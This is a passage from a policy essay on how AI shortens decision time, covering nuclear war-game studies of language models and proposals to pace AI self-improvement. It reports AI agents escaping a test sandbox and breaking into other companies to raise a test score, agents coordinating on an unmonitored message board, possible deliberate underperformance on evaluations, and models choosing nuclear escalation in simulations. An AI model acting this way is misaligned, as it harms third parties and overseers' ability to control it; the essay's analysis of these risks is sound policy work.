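A cautious model became aggressive when Payne's scenarios had deadlines. The deadlines counted turns, not minutes, so the models didn't have to think faster as the end approached, but a losing side had no later chance to recover. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the scenario can't be fully separated. The result is evidence about how a model behaves when it is running out of chances to act, which matters in a nuclear crisis, but it provides little evidence about the effects of haste.

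The games included accidents, in which a random mechanism replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and the rival model saw only the resulting action. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

Two other studies concern the judgment of language models, not their speed. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did; the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices, so the models were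 poor stand-ins for people who disagree.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 expert-written scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. A leader who consulted such a model once could therefore mistake a chance answer for a consistent recommendation, and would need time to ask again.

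AI Frontiers replies that studies like Payne's test a decision no government will hand over to AI. It argues that leaders trust their own judgment too much to let software make the most important choice of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up control. Nuclear targets are also mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces have little use for the rapid targeting software they want in conventional war. The Chinese military published more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That last evidence is weak, because a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

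The argument about delegation is convincing, but the accompanying claim that leaders won't blindly follow AI advice is less reassuring. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach a leader, who may not know which parts came from a model. AI Frontiers itself predicts that AI will make war more likely through its influence on people, by fuelling an arms race, spreading false information and enabling weapons that leave leaders less time to decide.

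### How AI could give leaders more time

Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a launch "could buy back time" for those who must respond. In the illustrative timeline, cutting checking from four minutes to one gave the leader three more minutes, a fifth more than before. Better software could also dismiss some false alarms before they reached a leader. CSIS adds that a system trained on past crises would tend to classify an extra surveillance flight as routine, since such flights are common and wars are rare. But a warning system trained on simulated attacks might lack this tendency, because its designers choose how many attacks to include in the training data.

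A country can gain far more time by making sure some of its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Strategists call this a secure second-strike capability. A leader with missiles on hidden submarines doesn't have to decide before the first explosion, because retaliation remains possible hours or days later. Horowitz expects countries confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, and more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

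AI could also undermine that confidence. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by RAND warned that faster analysis and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. For example, if an attacker needs 30 minutes to process a sighting and its missile flies for 15, a mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel up to 30 kilometres before the missile arrives. If software cuts the processing to five minutes, the launcher can travel only about 13 kilometres, and the area to search shrinks by four fifths.

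Even so, a first strike would have to catch nearly all the launchers at once. Horowitz doubts this is practical, because launchers keep moving while the attacker relays sightings to its forces, and an opponent in a crisis will be trying to hide them. Tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries as well as better algorithms. But a country that wrongly believes its forces are exposed will hurry just as much as if they were.

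AI may also slow leaders down by giving them more to argue about. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences, the experts immediately asked how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. A fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest would add further delay, because officials would have to check it while the public demanded action.

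Delay of this kind can improve a decision. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest using AI to propose options that nobody has considered and to argue against the plan everyone prefers. But AI could also discourage dissent. One participant compared an AI adviser to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and junior analysts might hesitate to contradict it. The workshop was a discussion in which nothing was timed, and people who had used the assistant for years might have asked fewer questions. Ten minutes of questions about the software would hardly matter in a crisis that lasts thirteen days, but would take up two thirds of the time if leaders had only fifteen minutes to decide.

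Horowitz reconciles the hopeful and the worried arguments by assigning them to different stages of a technology's life. At first, people trust it more than it deserves. After some failures, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. A faster warning system may therefore add no useful time in the first two stages. Officers who trust it too much will act on its answer without using the extra minutes, and those who trust it too little may ignore a correct report that an alarm is false.

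### When the saved minutes go to deliberation

Leaders are most likely to use saved time for thinking if waiting carries little risk, which again depends on having nuclear forces that can survive an attack. A leader who believes the country's missiles will be destroyed on the ground could also use that time to launch them sooner.

Somebody also has to reserve the saved time in advance, because if software finishes checking three minutes early, staff can start the conference three minutes early and press for an answer at once. A government could instead require a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm the attack before anyone recommends a launch. The saved minutes would then go to the check that helped Petrov. This works only if the two kinds of sensor don't feed the same software, because one faulty model could misread both.

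Rivals can eliminate the warning time gained from faster software. Moving a submarine close enough to shorten a missile's flight by ten minutes removes more than three times what the software saved. The gain is therefore more secure if the two sides also limit where they put their weapons, or at least don't respond to each other's better warning systems with faster missiles.

Finally, people have to be free to use the time to disagree. Petrov reached the right answer in five minutes because he was willing to report a conclusion that his instruments contradicted. An officer who expected to be punished for doubting the system might not have done so even with thirty minutes.

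These conditions are easier to meet over days than over minutes. In the last half hour, the missile's flight and the procedures for sending orders take up much of the time, and AI can do little about either. In the days before, it can help staff check intelligence and compare options. But if the conventional war also moves faster, a crisis that would once have lasted thirteen days might lead to a nuclear decision after two days.

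### Measures that add minutes or days

The best-known safeguard is a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made one in 2022. In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use them. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 then called for keeping a human in the loop. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made some form of this commitment by August 2026.

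These promises exclude a fully automatic launch, but they don't give leaders more time to decide. A president who approves a strike after ninety seconds with a machine's assessment has kept the promise. AI Frontiers regards such measures as symbolic, and argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered handing the decision to AI. A promise would do more if it also covered the warning systems that inform the decision. American policy partly did this in 2022 by requiring a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Horowitz suggests that countries could also negotiate about human involvement in early warning.

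Lower alert levels add far more time. If a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles and needs a day to fit them, no false alarm can lead it to launch within half an hour. But in a crisis, a country that starts fitting its warheads seems to be preparing an attack. If one side needs 24 hours to do this and the other needs six, the faster side has 18 hours to exploit its lead. Removing warheads is therefore safest when a country also has submarines at sea and inspectors can confirm that both sides have removed theirs.

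A government can also keep its missiles ready but give up the plan to launch them on warning. This requires no inspections or agreement with a rival, because the main purpose is to protect the government from its own false alarms. But the government has to believe that enough of its forces would survive an attack.

Hotlines shorten the time it takes to ask a rival what is happening. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct link the following year. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on naval encounters, under which countries could explain in advance what their systems are for and report accidents afterwards. This would help with a problem in Payne's games, where a rival couldn't tell an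 accident from a deliberate attack.

Telling a rival that software caused an accidental attack may not prevent retaliation. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. The rival may also suspect that the explanation is a lie, since outsiders can't see how much autonomy a weapon had. A hotline is most useful if the two sides have already exchanged enough information to make such an explanation believable.

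The remaining measure, proposed by White, is to make restraint the default, for instance by having a machine hold its fire if it loses contact or receives conflicting signals. A navy could still pre-authorise its ships to shoot down incoming missiles, but require a new human decision before they strike the ship or base that launched them. This puts a pause into an exchange even if only one side adopts it, because a flash war continues only if both sides keep firing back. However, an opponent might exploit the pause, for instance by jamming communications so that the defender's weapons do not fire.

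Experts weighed a similar choice about safety rules for drones and unmanned ships in a war game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them, because this was the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms (Breaking Defense, 2024). In their view, then, each side has its own reasons to slow its machines down, as in an assurance game. That may not hold for weapons that offer a decisive first strike, and AI Frontiers would prioritize limits on hypersonic missiles over further promises about who decides to launch.

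## AI development itself: research that moves faster than the institutions governing it

Hypersonic missiles take years to design and build, which gives governments some time to negotiate limits on them. AI systems change much faster, partly because companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Under full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its successor with no human involvement. No company has reached that point, but partial automation already speeds up research, while the governments overseeing it still rely on hearings, votes and recruitment.

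### Who learns of a new capability first

| Phase | AI developer | Government | Whose work AI has shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Staff test a model during and after training | Officials rely on the company, outside testers or an incident | Mainly the developer's |
| Analysing | Researchers work out what the model can do, with help from other models | Evaluators study whatever data and access the company allows | Both, but the developer has better models and more data |
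| Approving | Executives decide on training, internal use and release | Officials use existing powers, or legislators create new ones | Neither's by much |
| Executing | Engineers start a training run or put the model to work | Agencies issue an order and enforce it | Mainly the developer's |
| Adapting | Staff discover what went wrong and change the training | Agencies revise the rules | Neither's by much |

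Developers also start observing a new model before governments do. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay by Fist and Khan from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If a government examines models only at release, a model may therefore already be helping to build its successor when the government first examines it.

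Developers can be slow to discover their own mistakes, though. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board. He says OpenAI detected this only after the break-in, so feedback on that part of the training took months, even though the agents could act in seconds.

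Governments can act quickly when they already have the power to. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners and give officials no way to judge whether a model is safe.

Building such a method takes longer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a Californian think tank, found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework set out how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure a model's abilities or who would assess them. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification, because the technology was likely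 to advance faster than government could respond. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar complaint in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside estimate of how far AI has sped up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with a clear definition of success about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

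METR's main public evidence, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute more quickly, and judged that most of the current speed-up probably came from using AI in research. It was less sure about late 2025, when it thought other causes played a large part.

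Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model said AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. Both numbers could be right, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold speed-up in 55 per cent of the work, with none in the rest, would roughly double the overall pace. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had made this criticism in May, when it concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk.

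The amount of code merged is also an imperfect measure of research speed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied at least a doubling of each researcher's effective output from coding agents alone. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it. Progress also doesn't necessarily speed up as much as output per researcher, because experiments still need computing time.

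A faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three of four public measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic had been selling such models for months by October 2025, so their arrival probably explains only part of the later doubling.

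Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, so the people with the best evidence about the pace of AI have good reason to withhold it from those who need it to make rules.

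METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, found that the public version understated the acceleration. Meanwhile, Anthropic finished training one model in August or September and another in September or October, so by the time METR described the company in November, Anthropic was already using better tools than when METR began studying it.

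### What a doubled pace does to a 90-day review

At twice the earlier pace, as much progress happens during a 90-day review as once happened in 180 days. The table shows the same conversion for other periods, using METR's central estimate and the two alternatives it considered plausible.

| Calendar time | Earlier progress at 1.3 times the pace | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 18 days | 28 days | 42 days |
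| 6 weeks | 55 days | 84 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | 117 days | 180 days | 270 days |

The reviewers would have to finish in 45 days for no more progress to occur during a review than before. They can do that if most of the review consists of automated tests, which also benefit from better AI, but not if they need to see how people misuse a model over several months.

The conversion measures progress on an index, and a ten-point rise may add very little danger or a great deal. A review of one model also stays valid however fast others improve. But if the company replaces that model before the review ends, the findings come too late to affect how people use it.

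### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same idea to the whole of society. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On the paper's 2025 figures, the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of computing could do about ten times as much work as the year before, so the total work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. If AI did 1 per cent as much research as people, at these rates it would do about a quarter as much a year later and nearly six times as much after two years.

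The link between more effort and more progress is less certain, because extra researchers can't make a drug trial finish sooner. The paper's forecast allows for this, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or medicine.

To show what this would mean for decisions, the paper imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, less than the 43 hours that Kennedy's advisers spent in recorded meetings. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. If thinking also sped up tenfold, only the dates would change. But people and institutions would not keep up, so the paper offers a second comparison, in which technology advances as it really did but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a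 day.

According to the paper, aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that does what they intend, could solve some of the hardest problems. But people can't wait for it when a problem will arrive before it exists, or when a solution works only if they start early. Agreements to share power, for example, need to be made early. While nobody knows which country or company will be ahead, each has a reason to accept a guaranteed share as insurance, but the winner loses that reason once it has won.

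Reform of a slow institution also has to start early. Suppose reliable AI advice is three years away, the reform takes five years and the need for it arrives in six. A government that waits for the advice will finish two years late. If the reform took only two years, the government could wait. So governments can postpone rules that are easy to change later, such as the details of taxing AI companies, but should start now on limits to the concentration of power. The paper also recommends removing obstacles to governments' own use of AI, since an agency can't benefit from AI advice, however good, if it isn't allowed to use the software.

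More time doesn't always help rivals avoid a war. The political scientist James Fearon showed that because war is costly, there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, though making it hold can be difficult. If one country will soon be able to disarm the other and can't make a believable promise not to, there may be no peaceful arrangement that both have a reason to keep, however long they negotiate. In other cases a workable arrangement exists, such as shared control of the most powerful systems, but leaders don't understand the technology well enough to find it in time. Extra months help most in those cases. Where no stable peace exists, governments have to change the situation itself, for instance with inspections that make promises believable or forces that could survive a surprise attack.

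### Whether a lead is a margin

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats a national lead in AI as room for error. If the United States is well ahead of China, it can use part of the lead to make its systems safe and still finish first. Fist and Khan likewise recommend extending the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks.

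The size of this margin depends on how fast the rival is moving. Suppose a rival needs six months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader wants to stop for four months of safety work. The leader would restart with two months to spare. If the rival also starts using AI for research and doubles its pace, it catches up in three months, a month before the safety work is finished. The lead could also end in a day if a spy stole the model.

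America's lead in AI gives its companies time for safety work only if something makes them all pause together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An American company that paused development for four months might fall behind its domestic competitors long before any Chinese company caught up.

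*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing for a lead provokes the rival. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, other states have a strong reason to stop the leader by force before it gets there. The race would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and winning would concentrate dangerous power at home. Katzke and Futerman see the contest as a trust dilemma, much like the assurance game.

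A shorter window strengthens this objection in one way, because a state that fears defeat within months has little time to find out whether the fear is justified. But the shorter window also makes the rival less able to respond, which could tempt the leader to hurry. And the argument for cooperation assumes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint, which nobody can test until they have a way to verify that restraint.

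*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. In their scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction, no state would bid for AI dominance because it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres.

Deterrence of this kind takes time to work. Suppose a rival needs six months to discover a project, agree on a response and carry out the sabotage. If the project would take a year from its first visible sign to a decisive lead, the rival has six months to spare. If the project moves twice as fast, the rival has no time to spare, and at three times the pace it acts two months too late.

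Detecting an acceleration may be the hardest part. Satellite photographs of new data centres might not have revealed Anthropic's, because METR found that growth in training compute didn't cause it. Even with invited access and help from the company's staff, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress down. A foreign intelligence agency could easily misjudge how far along a project was. If its government also feared missing the chance to act, it would have a reason to attack early on weak evidence, as in a nuclear crisis.

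If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows, and Aschenbrenner's argument holds up best of the three under a shorter window. If both sides speed up, there is less time for safety work and for sabotage, and an agreement made in advance becomes more valuable than either.

### The 2026 proposals

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It started with 1,134 signatories (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools could still save months if a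 slowdown is needed later, because a government that already knows how to verify one can order it much sooner.

Amodei went further in September by calling on companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, which would put independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordinate companies in democratic countries, and finally seek a global agreement. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but governments did not. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

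On 30 November Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026). A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety research. It has also moved the start of its next big training run from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

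A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could carry on with the previous one. Suppose the next model would take D days to build with the old tools, and the new model makes the work s times faster. Without a wait the job takes D/s days. With a wait of w days, researchers do w days' worth of work at the old speed and the rest at the new one:

w + (D − w)/s = D/s + w × (1 − 1/s)

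The delay is therefore w × (1 − 1/s). If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays its successor by 45 days, and Anthropic's 14-day trial would delay it by a week. If the new model makes research ten times faster, the 90-day wait delays the successor by 81 days. If the old tools can't finish the successor during the wait, the time between generations never falls below w, however large s is. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26.

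The rule has little effect while AI helps only modestly with AI research, and a large effect if self-improvement takes off, so people who doubt that self-improvement will take off may still accept it. The 90 days also give people guaranteed time to study each new model. But a regulator has to decide what counts as "much more capable", and a company might release many small improvements to stay below the threshold.

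AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer lag, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually have a model before its developer used it to build others. Another of the group's options would instead require companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serving customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from passing off work on capabilities as safety research, since they would have to share the results with competitors.

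The group sees a weakness in fixed percentages and lags, which don't slow progress most when slowing down would help most. A month gained late is worth more because the danger is greater by then and more capable AI can help with safety research. In principle the group would rather cap the risk. In its example, three companies may each run a 1 per cent risk of an AI takeover per month, or about 40 per cent in total over 17 months. If pacing stretched that period to 34 months at the same monthly risk, the total would rise to 64 per cent. Slowing down makes this period safer only if the monthly risk falls faster than the number of months grows.

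A limit can also depend directly on what a model can do. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model that reaches a set capability level without matching safeguards. The AI Futures Project considers a cap on the test scores of models that companies may use for AI research.

Both rules need a reliable measure of capability. According to the project, companies might deliberately make their models underperform when tested, but auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks. The nine-month lag depends instead on the date a training run ended, which inspectors can check more easily than the resulting model's capability.

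None of the voluntary measures binds competitors. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Embedded evaluators might at least show companies whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff now have office space and internal access at Anthropic and may publish without its approval, subject to limited redactions. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies give less access than they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property.

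### Are the rules a way to keep others out?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means using regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that the company's leaders were sincere. But people who sincerely believe in a rule can still write it to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made this argument about Amodei's latest proposals. He said that only companies that can afford large legal teams could comply, so the leading companies would be writing rules that keep others out. He also asked who would control the officials with the power to switch models off.

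A wait that applies only to the most advanced models would burden today's leaders the most and would not affect small companies. It becomes a barrier to newcomers when they get close to the frontier and have to pay for the same audits. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is a stronger reason for suspicion. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. But Amodei argued in his November essay that federal law should mostly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further.

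Le Pogam's worry about officials applies more to some policies than to others. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power affects every leading company equally, while a risk assessment, the policy it prefers, depends on judgement and so gives a hostile government more room to punish one company.

### Bottlenecks and faster institutions

AI progress may slow down even if no rules restrict it. Fist and Khan list several possible reasons: companies could run short of computing power or data, each further discovery could take more effort, and AI trained on problems with checkable answers might not do as well on messier ones. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

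Outside the laboratory, new medicines still need trials and new factories need power. Politics could also slow AI development. Fist and Khan mention a proposed ban on AI data centres, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform people's lives.

These obstacles give institutions time to deal with harms that come from widespread use, such as lost jobs, but they protect much less against harms that begin inside a company. The OpenAI agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test, before there was any product to adopt.

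Institutions could also speed up. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that they treat safety rules as software companies treat products, adopting a rough version early and revising it often. Waiting until researchers fully understand the risks could take decades. Critics would then ask how often a company revised its rules and whether it had answered its open questions, as well as how rigorous the first version was. This approach shortens the feedback delay without help from AI, but it depends on early mistakes being recoverable.

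AI could shorten other phases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes building tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that people already trust and use them when decisions start arriving faster. A regulator could have software read millions of lines of test records, compare them with past incidents and draft a rule the same day. Voting on the rule would take as long as before, and some of that time is useful because the people affected need a chance to object.

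An overseer that relies on AI also needs to know that the AI is independent of the company being overseen. In a note on how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's researchers, Kwa discloses that Claude checked the mathematics and that no second person did. A regulator in the same position could have another company's model repeat the check, which would cost very little, and pay someone to redo a sample of the calculations by hand.
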